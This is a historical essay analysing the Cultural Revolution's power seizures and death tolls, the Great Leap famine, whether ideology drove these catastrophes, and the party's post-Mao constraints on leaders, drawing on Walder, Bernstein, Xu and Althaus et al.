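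The students called themselves Red Guards. They could travel free by rail and print their own newspapers, and Mao reviewed them at mass rallies in Tiananmen Square. *From Red Guards to Thinking Individuals*, in Education About Asia, describes them waving his book at the rallies with tears in their eyes. They beat and humiliated teachers, ransacked houses and killed people from families that the party had classed as enemies. Memoirs describe this part of the Cultural Revolution most often, but it was the least deadly part, accounting for less than a tenth of the casualties recorded in local histories.

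### Officials against their own superiors

On 6 January 1967 rebels overthrew the government of Shanghai, and Mao approved. On 22 January the party's newspaper urged rebels everywhere to do the same. By the end of the month rebels had seized power in about half of China's cities and counties, and by the end of March in more than three quarters.

The sociologist Andrew Walder doubts historians' long-held assumption that students and workers carried out the power seizures, because the seizures happened too fast and in places with few of either. The median date was 23 January in the larger cities and 27 January in rural counties, where only 2.4 per cent of people had salaried jobs outside farming. Retired officials in one rural county that had a seizure told him that it had no university and almost no industry, and that most of its few hundred high-school students were away travelling. Officials,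 by contrast, were present in every county seat. They made up 47 per cent of salaried workers outside agriculture in the counties, compared with 11 per cent in the cities.

Walder and Lu (2017), in *The Dynamics of Collapse in an Authoritarian Regime*, argue that Chinese officials rebelled because they depended on the regime, though this dependence would seem to make rebellion very unlikely. The country's 2.4 million party and government functionaries in 1965 owed their living standards to their rank, had no other employer to go to, and worked under constant political surveillance. In the summer of 1966, every local leader had to find an "anti-party clique" in his own jurisdiction, since reporting that there was none would have made him a suspect. Many officials joined in these purges and defended their superiors against the students, some in groups called Scarlet Guards. In October, speakers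 at a party conference in Beijing denounced the local leaders for how they had run the campaign, and officials who had stood by those leaders began to change sides.

An official who defended his superior would be punished with him if the superior fell, but one who attacked his superior would suffer if the superior stayed in power. If the two penalties were equally bad, rebelling became safer once the superior's fall looked more likely than not. Each official who changed sides made the fall more likely, which gave those still deciding more reason to rebel. Officials could therefore rebel without a grievance or any particular belief in the cause.

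Walder's detailed evidence about what officials did comes from Guangxi, in the south, where the provincial party committee later compiled eighteen volumes of secret investigations. Guangxi was exceptionally violent, so its officials may not have been typical. The evidence on when the seizures happened is national, but a date in a county history does not show how much changed that day. Maoists complained at the time of "false power seizures", in which officials staged a takeover to keep the old leaders in place. Even so, it is hard to see how students and workers could have brought down so many rural governments in a few weeks.

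By the end of 1967, on a rough count, the purge had removed nearly two thirds of the Politburo, half the full members of the Central Committee and three quarters of the provincial party first secretaries. In October 1968 the Central Committee expelled Liu Shaoqi from the party and dismissed him from all his posts, and he died in custody the following year.

### The army between contradictory orders

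With the civilian government gone, only the army could have stopped the violence. In February 1967 several marshals and vice-premiers objected angrily at meetings of the top leadership. Mao sided with the Cultural Revolution group, after which the Politburo stopped functioning as a decision-making body.

At the end of January, Beijing ordered troops to support the power seizures and keep order, and by the end of March they had intervened in 70 per cent of cities and counties. Commanders had to choose which rebel groups to support, and the groups they rejected fought the ones they chose. In the Stanford News interview *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019), Walder concludes that the army's arrival created many of the factions and turned their quarrels into armed conflict.

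The commanders might still have suppressed the fighting if Mao had let them. On 6 April the party's military leadership issued a directive that took away nearly all their authority over the rebel left. The CIA's *Mao's 'Cultural Revolution' in 1967* describes this as a turning point. In July, soldiers and their civilian allies in Wuhan seized two of Mao's envoys while Mao was in the city. It was the closest the army came to open resistance, and it ended with the regional commander's dismissal.

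That summer, rebel factions fought with weapons taken from barracks and arms factories. In Chongqing they used cannons, tanks and warships, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cultural Revolution*, and a cemetery there holds about 400 of the dead, the youngest aged 14. Michael Schoenhals argues in *Why Don't We Arm the Left?* (2005) that Mao bears direct personal responsibility for this near civil war, because it followed from statements and policies made at the top.

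The fighting stopped in the second half of 1968, when the army suppressed the factions on Mao's orders, as Unger (2016) recounts in *Turmoil at the Grassroots in China's Cultural Revolution*. The army could have done so all along, but it obeyed Mao, and for more than a year he had not wanted it to.

### The killing that followed the return of order

The new local governments, called revolutionary committees, combined army officers, rebel leaders and approved officials. The share of cities and counties with one rose from 18 per cent at the end of 1967 to 91.5 per cent by November 1968. Most deaths in the Cultural Revolution occurred after these committees took office.

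Walder (2014), in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, used the annals of 2,213 cities and counties, nearly all of those outside Tibet. His team recorded each reported event's date, who carried it out and how many people it killed. They could link 176,226 deaths to particular events.

| Type of event | Reported events | Reported deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles between rebel factions | 4,376 | 30,937 | 18% |
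| Other violence by rebels | 3,563 | 6,109 | 3% |
| Cleansing of the Class Ranks | 2,015 | 96,109 | 55% |
| One Strike, Three Anti campaign | 1,782 | 9,281 | 5% |
| Other actions by authorities | 1,955 | 24,988 | 14% |
| Perpetrator unclear | 482 | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities were responsible for about three quarters of the deaths, and for more than 90 per cent of the victims of imprisonment, beatings or other persecution. Rebels mostly killed other rebels. Counting only events would wrongly suggest that rebels did most of the damage.

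The Cleansing of the Class Ranks, which ran mainly through 1968 and 1969, was a hunt for hidden enemies. Revolutionary committees investigated people for their family background, past politics or foreign ties. Some victims were executed after political trials, and others died or killed themselves during interrogation. A further campaign in 1970, One Strike, Three Anti, persecuted nearly two million people in the recorded cases but killed far fewer. Walder compares the Cleansing to Stalin's purges of the late 1930s and concludes that it went far beyond what was needed to stop the rebels, who had already lost.

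These shares are reliable only if the compilers omitted about the same proportion of killings by rebels as of killings by authorities. They probably did not, but correcting for the most likely bias would strengthen Walder's conclusion. Official histories written after Mao emphasized the chaos rebels had caused, so compilers had more reason to omit killings by revolutionary committees and soldiers.

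In parts of the south, whole communities took part in the killing. In *Collective Killings in Rural China during the Cultural Revolution*, Su (2011) studies villages where people killed neighbours whom the party had classed as landlords or rich peasants two decades earlier. Local leaders and militia usually organised the killings. Su argues that Beijing's language had marked these families as enemies, while the collapse of ordinary government left nobody to protect them. In *It Takes A Village…*, a review of the book, Dikötter notes that villagers used hardwood clubs even where they had rifles, because they did not want to waste bullets.

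Such deaths are difficult to trace. Su found no official record of the killing of six people in Xiaojiang, a village in Jianghua county. The county's gazetteer mentions a wave of "illegal killings" that left 743 dead in 1967, and the six may be among them. Investigators knew more about Dao county, in the same province. In 1986 a state magazine sent the journalist Tan Hecheng to report on the official inquiry there. According to the Pulitzer Center, regional party officials had explicitly ordered the killings he covered. The Guangxi investigators counted 82,868 deaths in their province, where the worst massacres took place in August and September 1968.

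### How many people died

The annals record 232,799 deaths, including those that Walder's team could not tie to an event. The true number must be much higher, because many compilers described killings without giving a figure, and Walder's team entered those as zero. Censorship also varied widely by province. The annals of Anhui record only 638 deaths, while those of Guangdong record 32,373.

To correct for this, Walder used 17 places outside Guangxi for which he also had internal party figures. On average, their published annals included 26.7 per cent of the deaths in the internal count. For a low estimate, he took the death rate in annals that reported any deaths at all, which implied 309,091 nationally, and adjusted it for under-reporting:

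309,091 ÷ 0.267 ≈ 1.16 million.

For a high estimate he applied the internal death rate in the 17 places, 2.1 per thousand, to China's whole population:

0.0021 × 731 million ≈ 1.53 million.

Walder gives a range of 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths. Both ends depend on the same 17 places, less than 1 per cent of the total, and the low estimate is sensitive to how he averaged them. If the 17 annals are pooled instead of averaged one by one, they include only 15.5 per cent of the internally recorded deaths, and dividing by that share would give about 2 million. Walder treats 2.42 million as an absolute ceiling because it assumes that the whole country was as deadly as Guangxi.

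Walder later found a 1996 report in a Hong Kong magazine about two secret inquiries by the Central Committee. The first, in 1982, put the deaths at 1.2 million. The second, in 1987, was more thorough and put them at 1.7 million, with rebels again responsible for only about a quarter. Walder now thinks the number was close to 1.6 million. The inquiries are known only at second hand, but the party is unlikely to have exaggerated the deaths.

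Walder and Su (2003), in *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, used 1,520 county annals to estimate that 750,000 to 1.5 million people died in rural China, about as many were permanently injured, and 36 million suffered some form of persecution. Walder later used fuller data to estimate that 22 to 30 million people were persecuted in the whole country, which is lower than the earlier rural figure but still about 19 people for each one who died. Counting close relatives, he thinks the persecution affected well over 100 million people, and many more watched neighbours lose everything on vague charges.

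On these figures, the famine killed at least ten times as many people as the Cultural Revolution. The Cultural Revolution killed about 2 of every thousand people, compared with 5 to 7 in Stalin's Great Terror of 1937 and 1938. Because China's population was so large, a moderate death rate still produced one of the largest political death tolls of the century.

### Lin Biao, Mao and the reversal

Mao declared the Cultural Revolution over in 1969, and the party's new constitution named Lin Biao as his successor. Two years later Lin fled the country, accused of plotting a coup, and died when his plane crashed in Mongolia. Lin had done more than anyone to build the cult of Mao, and when the party declared him a traitor, many believers lost faith in it.

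The worst of the killing had ended before Mao died. He had also allowed some repair: universities had begun to admit students again, although by political recommendation instead of examination, and Deng Xiaoping had returned to office in 1973. But Mao would not let anyone repudiate the Cultural Revolution itself. In April 1976 he removed Deng a second time because he suspected that Deng wanted to do so.

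Mao died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his designated successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Jiang Qing and her three closest allies, the "Gang of Four", with the help of the veteran marshal Ye Jianying and the head of Mao's bodyguard. In 1977 universities held a national entrance examination for the first time in more than a decade. Deng returned to office again, the party began clearing the names of its victims, and in 1981 it formally condemned the Cultural Revolution.

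Mao's death was necessary for this reversal but not sufficient. The Gang of Four controlled much of the press and had supporters in Shanghai's militia, and if they had acted first, the country might have stayed on Mao's course for years. The men who arrested them had survived partly because Mao never finished destroying the old elite. They did not try anything of the kind until he was dead, even when he was so ill that he could barely speak.

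The Great Leap Forward had ended differently. Mao was in good health in 1960 and 1961, but he let his colleagues retreat from it because the party could see that the harvest had failed and still had a working hierarchy to send grain and change the rules. Better information in 1959 might have saved millions of people. In 1966 and 1967 the leaders knew well enough what was happening, but the people who might have corrected the policy were the ones it was meant to destroy. The contrast was weaker by 1968, when Mao had a hierarchy again. Its officials killed for much the same reason that their predecessors had seized grain: it was dangerous to seem less zealous than the campaign demanded.

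## What makes a catastrophe ideologically driven

An official who seized grain or hunted for class enemies out of fear did not have to believe in communism. If many officials were like that, it isn't obvious what people mean when they say that ideology drove the famine and the Cultural Revolution. They could mean any of three things:

1. Ideology supplied the goal. Leaders began the campaign to bring about what their doctrine promised.
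2. Ideology stopped correction. Once the harm was visible, the doctrine made it dangerous or unthinkable to change course.
3. Ideology justified the deaths. People saw the victims' deaths as an acceptable price, or wanted them dead.

What we can predict from the record depends on whether people died because the leader had a bad plan or because he regarded them as enemies, since better information can save people only in the first case.

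### Testing the three meanings

The Great Leap Forward combined an ideological goal with ordinary national ambition. Mao wanted to outproduce Britain and to reach communism before the Soviet Union, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Meyskens (2022) notes in *Mao Zedong* that the campaign also aimed to raise living standards and secure a leading place for China in the world. A non-Marxist nationalist could have shared most of these goals but would have had less reason to ban private grain stores and make everyone eat in communal kitchens.

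Ideology did more damage by preventing the correction of mistakes. Subordinates hide bad news from most dictators, but Chinese officials could also treat a report of hunger as an attack on socialism. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, reviews a collection of party documents that shows this. A county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 letters and labelled the anonymous ones "anti-socialist". In one letter, an official in the propaganda department told Mao about false harvest figures and mass starvation. The local authorities humiliated the official in public and sent him to hard labour. In 1959 and 1960 the party labelled millions of officials rightists, and in 1961 it emerged that most of the labels were wrong.

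It is harder to establish whether ideology also justified the famine deaths. In March 1959 Mao told a party conference in Shanghai that when food is short "it is better to let half the people die" so that the rest can eat their fill. Some scholars take this as proof that he accepted mass death, while others think he was talking about cutting industrial projects. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole because Mao had worried about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan in October 1958 and, soon after the Shanghai meeting, about 25 million people at risk of starving.

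Some local officials excused deaths in the name of socialism. In a Sichuan commune where 14.5 per cent of the members had died, the party secretary reportedly said that a few dead were nothing and that the socialist system made deaths inevitable. His superiors reported this in 1961, when Mao was blaming the disaster on lower-level officials, so they had a motive to make him sound callous. Even if the quotation is accurate, it shows that he accepted deaths as unavoidable under socialism, not that he or the leadership wanted peasants to starve.

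In the Cultural Revolution, ideology marked people out to be killed. During the civil war of the 1940s, party work teams sorted villagers into five classes. According to *On Contradiction* in New Politics, the party decided that at least 10 per cent of the rural population were landlords or rich peasants, although villages varied greatly. Two decades later, the villagers in Su's study used those labels to choose which neighbours to kill. Doctrine explains the choice of victims less well where rebel factions fought each other, since both sides usually claimed to be defending Mao.

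The movement's goal is also disputed. Mao wanted to get rid of Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, a motive that can be explained without ideology. But he had already demoted Liu by August 1966, five months before he approved the power seizures, and a struggle with two rivals does not easily account for everything that followed. Correction failed for a simpler reason than in the famine, since the leaders could see the violence but Mao did not want to stop it.

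### Five explanations

Historians and social scientists have offered several causes that compete with ideology or work through it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Communist doctrine | Disasters wherever committed communists rule | Long periods of communist rule without one |
| Mao's personality and hold on power | Disasters that start and stop with his decisions | Large differences between provinces |
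| Officials' incentives | Most deaths where officials had most to gain or fear | Why the campaigns began |
| Central planning | Famine when harvests fall and quotas do not | Planned economies that had bad harvests but no famine |
| Regionally administered totalitarianism | Provinces competing at whatever the leader rewards | Why the leader chose a particular goal |

In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), Dikötter comes close to the first explanation, calling the famine a direct result of forcing villagers into communes. But hunger was spreading before the communes existed. A summary that the party's central office circulated on 25 April 1958 described acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. In Anhui, 1.3 million people had no food supplies, and in one county in Gansu, 795 people had died after their bodies swelled from malnutrition. Bernstein attributes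 these shortages to the previous winter's grain collection, which officials carried out during a harsh campaign against rightists. Pressure to meet targets could therefore cause hunger even without communes, though the communes made it much worse.

Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, attributes the famine to "a Mao Zedong brainstorm" that became government policy. He points out that earlier Chinese famines were regional, while this one spread as far as the Chinese state did. This is good evidence against a natural cause, but it does not show that Mao's character alone was enough to cause the famine, because death rates varied widely between provinces under the same leader, doctrine and plan. In 1960 the registered death rate was 54 per thousand in Sichuan and 52.3 in Guizhou, but only 12.3 in Shaanxi.

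The famine's severity depended partly on provincial leaders and how far they could enforce their orders. Gooch (2018), in *Resistance is Futile?*, compared communities by how rugged their land was and by the politics of their provincial party secretary. Where the secretary was aligned with Mao, rugged terrain gave people extra protection from the famine. Gooch's explanation is that local leaders in rugged areas could more easily avoid carrying out the Great Leap Forward. If that is right, a provincial leader's zeal was most dangerous where the state could best act on it.

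In *Institutional Genes*, the Stanford economist Chenggang Xu (2025) combines several of these causes. He calls China's system regionally administered totalitarianism, in which the centre controls ideology, the party line and senior appointments but leaves most economic management and administration to the provinces and localities. Pei (2026) explains in *The Totalitarian Gene*, a review of the book, that the system began with the Leap. Mao suspected that the cautious central planners would resist his targets, so he took away their power over the economy and gave much of it to the provinces, while keeping control of who led the provinces.

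Under Mao, provincial leaders had to compete for his favour. They could do this by setting up radical institutions such as the communes, or by announcing false harvest figures, which led them to seize so much grain. The Cultural Revolution strengthened the provinces further, and the state transferred more than 98 per cent of its centrally controlled enterprises to local governments. After 1979 Beijing began promoting officials for economic growth, and the same competition led them to court investors and protect private businesses.

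It is hard to blame the famine on central planning as such, because Mao had pushed the central planners aside by the time it began. Meng and colleagues found that fixed quotas still mattered, but the planners might have set less absurd ones if they had kept their authority.

Xu describes ideology mainly as a "governing tool" that gives the regime legitimacy and cohesion and helps it mobilise people. He observes that Liu Shaoqi's belief in the official doctrine did not protect him once he had crossed Mao. But if the competition between provinces that Xu describes can produce either a famine or an economic boom, the outcome depends on what the leader rewards. Mao's reasons for rewarding communes and claims of impossible harvests were at least partly ideological.

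### Other communist countries

The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933 happened without China's regional system. Moscow planned the economy, collectivised the farms and took grain from the countryside. About 3.9 million of Ukraine's 31 million people died, more than nine-tenths of them in rural areas, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017). The famine killed one person in eight in Ukraine, a much higher proportion than in China as a whole. Another Soviet famine followed in 1946 and 1947. But after Stalin died in 1953, the country kept its doctrine and its planners for almost four decades without a comparable famine. When the harvest failed in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev bought grain abroad.

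Cambodia is the clearest case of ideology causing all three kinds of damage. The Khmer Rouge, who took power in 1975, emptied the cities, abolished money and called their programme a "Super Great Leap Forward", although China's Leap had ended in famine. One of their slogans was that Angkar, "the Organisation", could not make mistakes. They executed people they considered enemies and starved many others. By January 1979, roughly a fifth or more of the population had died. Cambodia never had the imperial bureaucracy to which Xu traces China's system, so such a disaster can happen without it.

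Communist Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Vietnam's ruling party had also done serious harm, executing thousands of supposed landlords during its land reform in the 1950s. But in 1956 it publicly admitted errors, and its leader, Truong Chinh, lost his post. It later tried to collectivise farming in the south, but abandoned the policy in the 1980s after food shortages. Vietnam's leaders generally shared power more than China's did under Mao, which may explain why they could reverse harmful policies sooner.

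Cuba is harder to fit into a theory about unchecked leaders. Fidel Castro dominated the country for nearly half a century. In 1970 he diverted labour from much of the economy to try to harvest ten million tons of sugar, much as Mao had diverted peasants to make steel. The harvest fell short and the rest of the economy suffered, but Cubans did not starve in large numbers, and Castro admitted the failure in public. Cuba was richer and more urban than China had been in 1958, and it had Soviet aid. The same kind of mistake kills far more people where most families are already close to hunger.

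China after 1978 kept the party's monopoly on power and, at least officially, Mao Zedong Thought. Deng Xiaoping did not allow reform to challenge either. Officials' motives may not have changed much either. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues guess that only 5 to 25 per cent of today's party members are true believers, and note that 40 per cent believe in feng shui. Nobody knows the figures for 1958, but careerists and frightened men carried out much of the Great Leap Forward. The leaders' goal and their willingness to abandon failed policies clearly did change. The comparison cannot show which mattered more, because both changed at about the same time.

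All these governments professed some form of Marxism-Leninism, so doctrine alone cannot explain why their records differ so much. The worst disasters came under leaders who were trying to transform society quickly and whom nobody could stop. That pattern rests on a handful of cases, and sharing power did not always prevent mass killing. Mao's colleagues shared the belief that counter-revolutionaries deserved to die, so in the early 1950s they willingly supported a campaign that executed about 700,000 people by the party's own count.

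### The worst atrocities since 1800

Althaus and colleagues examine the role of ideology in a much larger set of cases. Their definition of fanaticism requires certainty, hatred and a readiness to use any means, so a Nazi who was open to changing his mind would not fully fit. They conclude that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the Second World War and the killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states, and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

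By "major driver" they mean that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. They think it was plausibly the most important cause of the Cultural Revolution. This claim is easier to defend for the choice of victims than for the timing of the violence, which rose and fell with Mao's decisions about the army and the party.

They also classified deaths from mass violence by the type of regime and by motive, using events that killed more than 500,000 people. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of private life as well as politics, account for 60 per cent of the deaths. Other authoritarian regimes account for 30 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. Fanatical actors of all kinds were responsible for 69 per cent and non-fanatical actors for 16 per cent, which leaves about 15 per cent in neither group. Their totals imply the following division, in millions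 of deaths:

| | Fanatical actors | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Everyone else | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

Fanatical actors caused 90 per cent of the deaths under totalitarian regimes but only 36 per cent of the deaths elsewhere. Fanaticism and total power occur together so often in the data that their effects are hard to separate. Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism usually comes first, because Hitler, Lenin, Stalin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that the deeper problem was the destruction of accountability, which left people unable to stop decisions that harmed them.

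Mao's career partly supports that reply. Between 1961 and 1965 there is little sign that his convictions weakened, but he had less control over daily policy, and China had no disaster on the scale of those before and after. The killings of the early 1950s support the other side. A fanatic probably needs power to do harm on this scale, and unchecked power is probably more dangerous when a fanatic holds it.

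Althaus and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. They are not historians and are uncertain about many classifications. The death tolls are rough, especially for the Dungan Revolt, a nineteenth-century war in north-western China. They count the Second World War as three events but could have counted it as one. Adjusting for world population would probably have added the Napoleonic Wars to the list and reduced the number of fanatical atrocities among the ten worst from eight to seven. None of this would overturn their main finding, which depends mostly on a few enormous cases.

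*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) uses an independent dataset and similarly finds that all three factors are associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020. In Eswaran's model, groups attack to gain territory, and a sense of "us" and "them" makes them more willing to do so. On this view, communist doctrine is one of several sources of the same kind of hostility.

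Althaus and colleagues leave the Great Leap Forward off the list of atrocities because they attribute its deaths to "delusional agricultural theories" instead of intentional killing. They also cite the Leap as an example of how ideological dogma leads to terrible decisions. These positions are compatible because ideology can stop leaders from correcting an error even when they don't want anyone to die. But a reader who sees Mao's name on the list may assume that it includes the Leap's famine, by far his largest disaster.

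They apply the rule unevenly too. Their figures for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt include deaths from hunger and disease, which they estimate at about half of each total. They explain that nineteenth-century records rarely make it possible to separate these deaths cleanly from violent ones, and that armies often caused the starvation deliberately.

One of the authors argued in the discussion that adding famines would not change the results much, and described the Leap as "clearly driven by fanatical ideological zealotry". Arithmetic supports the first claim. Adding 30 million deaths from the Leap raises the fanatical share from 69 to 72 per cent. Then adding the 25 to 30 million deaths they cite for famines in British India, as non-fanatical, lowers it to about 65 per cent. The shares by regime type could change more. If Britain counts as a democracy and is held responsible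 for India, the democratic share rises from under 3 per cent to around a tenth.

### Did it matter that Mao meant well?

Althaus and colleagues exclude accidental deaths because they think deliberate killing is better evidence of what a government ultimately wants. Effective altruists who debate China and AI also disagree about accidental deaths. One side sees the Great Leap Forward as a well-meant mistake of a kind that greater understanding and capacity make rarer, while the other thinks such an accident could happen again. The first side grants that the outcome is what matters and that the Leap is some evidence of a tendency, so the disagreement is about how quickly governments stop making such mistakes.

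The months after the Lushan meeting of July 1959 are a good test of whether ideology drove the famine, because Mao had already seen what his policies could do. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), by the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, shows that in late autumn 1958 Mao strongly condemned officials who worked peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that a major cause was the pressure on officials to avoid looking like rightists. But after his clash with Peng Dehuai at Lushan, he started a harsher campaign against rightists and revived the policies he had condemned, and he pushed both into the spring of 1960. He then expressed concern about deaths again, but did not apply enough pressure to stop them.

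Bernstein concludes that Mao "wilfully ignored" what he had learned. In law, this would be closer to recklessness than to murder or an honest mistake. Mao may not have known how many people were dying that winter, because local officials were intercepting letters. But they were acting under the kind of pressure whose effects Mao had described a year earlier. The philosopher John Gray, writing in the New Statesman (2010), thinks that changing direction as late as the summer of 1959 could have limited the deaths to millions instead of tens of millions.

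Mao understood the danger of famine better in August 1959 than in early 1958, yet many more people died after he had learned of it. This is strong evidence that understanding alone does not make such disasters rarer. Greater state capacity did not help either, because the state used it to collect more grain.

But intentions still mattered. In October 1960 Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, about 14 per cent of its population. He was shocked and ordered investigations, although he blamed class enemies and lower-level officials instead of himself or the provincial leaders. A ruler who wanted the peasants dead would have had no reason to react that way. By contrast, the revolutionary committees of 1968 knew they were killing people, and more news of deaths would not have stopped them.

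The record therefore partly supports each side. A leader's motive helps to predict what might persuade him to stop, but good intentions are little protection if he can ignore harm he already knows about. The pessimistic prediction proved correct for Mao. Less than six years after the Xinyang report, he began a second catastrophe, the Cultural Revolution, in which much of the killing was deliberate.

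## The constraints built after Mao

Most of the leaders who took charge in the late 1970s had suffered under Mao, and they wanted rules that would restrain the next leader whatever his intentions. The party had adopted several of the same rules in 1956, but Mao overrode them within two years. The later rules can only have made China safer if they, or the country, differed in some way from 1956.

### The precedent of 1956

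In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced the cult of Stalin. That September Deng presented a new party constitution to the Eighth Party Congress and told the delegates that a collective body, never an individual, must decide important questions. He said the party abhorred the "deification of an individual". In 1949, at Mao's own suggestion, the party had banned birthday celebrations for leaders and the naming of streets and enterprises after them. Eleven years had passed since the previous congress, so delegates would now serve five-year terms and meet every year to question the Central Committee. According to Wikipedia's *8th National Congress of the Chinese Communist Party*, the delegates also removed Mao Zedong Thought from the party constitution.

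Deng also warned the congress that harsh or widespread punishment would create fear in the party. A year later he managed the day-to-day running of the Anti-Rightist Campaign.

Mao began to undo the work of the congress in January 1958. In *Talks At The Nanning Conference*, Mao (1958) complained that some officials presented only finished plans, called meetings in haste and practically forced people to approve them. He was targeting Zhou Enlai, the premier, and the economic planners, who had slowed an earlier drive for growth, although the complaint sounds like a plea for wider consultation. They criticised themselves, and Zhou later offered to resign. In March Mao told a meeting in Chengdu that there were two kinds of personality cult and that one of them was correct. The congress met again in May 1958 to approve the policy behind the Great Leap Forward, and the next congress did not meet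 until 1969.

Nobody could enforce the 1956 rules against Mao. Deng had assured the delegates that the Central Committee corrected any party body that broke the principle of collective leadership, but he did not explain who would correct the committee's own chairman.

### What the party wrote down from 1980 to 1982

In February 1980 the Central Committee adopted twelve principles for political life inside the party. They required party committees to decide by majority and made the secretary an equal of the other members. Members had to tell their superiors the truth, and nobody could punish a member for voicing a mistaken opinion in a party meeting. If officials had followed those two rules in 1959, Peng Dehuai could have criticised the Leap safely, and county secretaries would have had less reason to invent harvests. The principles also repeated the 1949 ban on celebrating leaders' birthdays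 and naming places after them, which had not prevented the cult of Mao.

Deng (1980) gave the fullest diagnosis in *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a speech to the Politburo that August. He said that first secretaries decided everything in the name of party leadership, that committees seldom voted, and that leaders held several posts at once and kept them for life. He dated the breakdown to 1958 and 1959, when the party attacked first those who had opposed rash economic targets and then the "right deviationists". He thought Mao's character mattered less than the system around him, because good institutions could restrain bad people and poor ones could push even good people in the wrong direction.

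Deng proposed that a party secretary should have one vote like everyone else, and that the cabinet and local governments should run the government without orders from party committees. "No leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely," he said. His argument against concentrated power also worked against his main rival, Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, who was then party chairman, military chairman and premier. Deng opened the speech by announcing that Hua would give up the premiership.

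Deng recalled Mao's remark that Stalin's abuses would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States. He said Mao had understood this but had not fixed China's own system. Yet Deng wanted the reforms to strengthen the party's leadership, so he did not propose independent courts, a free press or rival parties. By September 1986 he was praising the existing structure for its quick decisions and warning against too much emphasis on checks and balances (Deng 1986).

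The party issued its official judgement on Mao in June 1981. Deng and Hu Yaobang, a reformer who had become the party's general secretary, oversaw the drafting. Deng (1981), in *Remarks On Successive Drafts of the "Resolution On Certain Questions"*, insisted that the drafters not exaggerate Mao's errors, because discrediting Mao would discredit the party and the state. In the final resolution, the party held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution but ranked his merits above his mistakes. It admitted that the Central Committee had failed to stop him and that the party had never turned its internal democracy into binding law. It described the famine only as serious losses to the country and people, and gave no death toll.

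About 4,000 officials had discussed an earlier draft of the resolution, so it was a far more collective document than anything Mao issued in his last decade. Its final approval was less collective, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Resolution on certain questions in the history of our party*. Members of the Central Committee proposed significant revisions a few days before the vote, and Deng replied that there was no time. At the same session, Hu Yaobang replaced Hua as party chairman and Deng became chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Communist Party of China's *Communique of the Sixth Plenary Session of the Eleventh Central Committee* (1981) lists Hua among the seven men who presided over the session.

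The party put much of this into a new constitution in September 1982. *Personality cults out* (1982), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted the constitution's central sentence: "The party forbids all forms of personality cult." The constitution also barred any member, whatever his position, from deciding a major issue alone. The party abolished the post of chairman and created a Central Advisory Commission, where old leaders could give advice without running anything. A diplomat in Beijing told the newspaper that nobody would ever again wield Mao's power.

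A new state constitution, the *Constitution Of The People's Republic Of China* (1982), followed three months later. It limited the president, the premier and the head of the legislature to two consecutive five-year terms. It did not limit the chairman of the state's military commission, and the party set no limit for its general secretary or its own military chairman. These posts carried the most power. The legislature abolished the presidential limit in 2018.

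In 1980 the legislature deleted the constitutional right to put up "big-character posters", the handwritten denunciations that Red Guards had pasted on walls. This reform made it harder for a leader to turn crowds against his colleagues, as Mao had done, but it also took away a legal way for citizens to criticise officials in public.

### Rules, habits and a different economy

Much of what people call institutionalisation consisted of practices that leaders followed and came to expect of one another, but that never became law. Other protections came from changes in how people farmed, traded and moved, which had little to do with how the Politburo made decisions.

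| Measure | What it addressed | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decisions in party committees | Mao and local secretaries deciding alone | Written rule |
| No punishment for opinions voiced in party meetings | The purge after Lushan | Written rule |
| Ban on personality cults | Mao's appeal to the public over his colleagues' heads | Written rule |
| Two-term limit for president and premier | Rule until death | Written rule, for state posts only |
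| Party congress every five years | No congress between 1958 and 1969 | Written rule, followed since 1977 |
| Retirement ages | Ageing leaders who could not leave safely | Written rule for most officials, habit at the top |
| Separate portfolios for top leaders | One man directing every field | Habit |
| Household farming and grain markets | Villagers with no grain of their own | Economic change |
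| Grain reserves and imports | Empty granaries in 1960 | Economic change |

In 1982 the party set retirement at 65 for ministers and provincial party secretaries and at 60 for their deputies, with an exception for a few senior leaders. For Politburo members, the leaders agreed in 1997 on an unpublished limit of 70, and from 2002 they did not reappoint anyone who had reached 68. Members of the Standing Committee meanwhile divided the work, so that one oversaw the economy, another propaganda and another the police. This gave each member some power to resist interference in his field, but also let him hide what went on there.

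The cult of Mao shrank through both orders and example. *China halts Mao personality cult* (The Press, August 1980) reported a Chinese newspaper's complaint that it would be terrible to build memorial halls everywhere old revolutionaries had been. But Mao's portrait stayed on Tiananmen Gate, and his body remained on display in the square.

The economic changes probably did more than any party rule to prevent another famine. In the late 1970s villagers in Anhui, where the famine had been especially severe, began dividing collective land among households. Each household delivered an agreed amount and kept the rest. In *Questions in the Job Responsibility Systems of Agricultural Production* (1980), the party admitted that the collective economy was still weak and partly blamed "ultraleft interruptions". It first accepted household contracts mainly for poor and remote areas, but by the end of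 1983 nearly all rural families had one. The communes disappeared, and the grain harvest rose from about 305 million tons in 1978 to 407 million in 1984.

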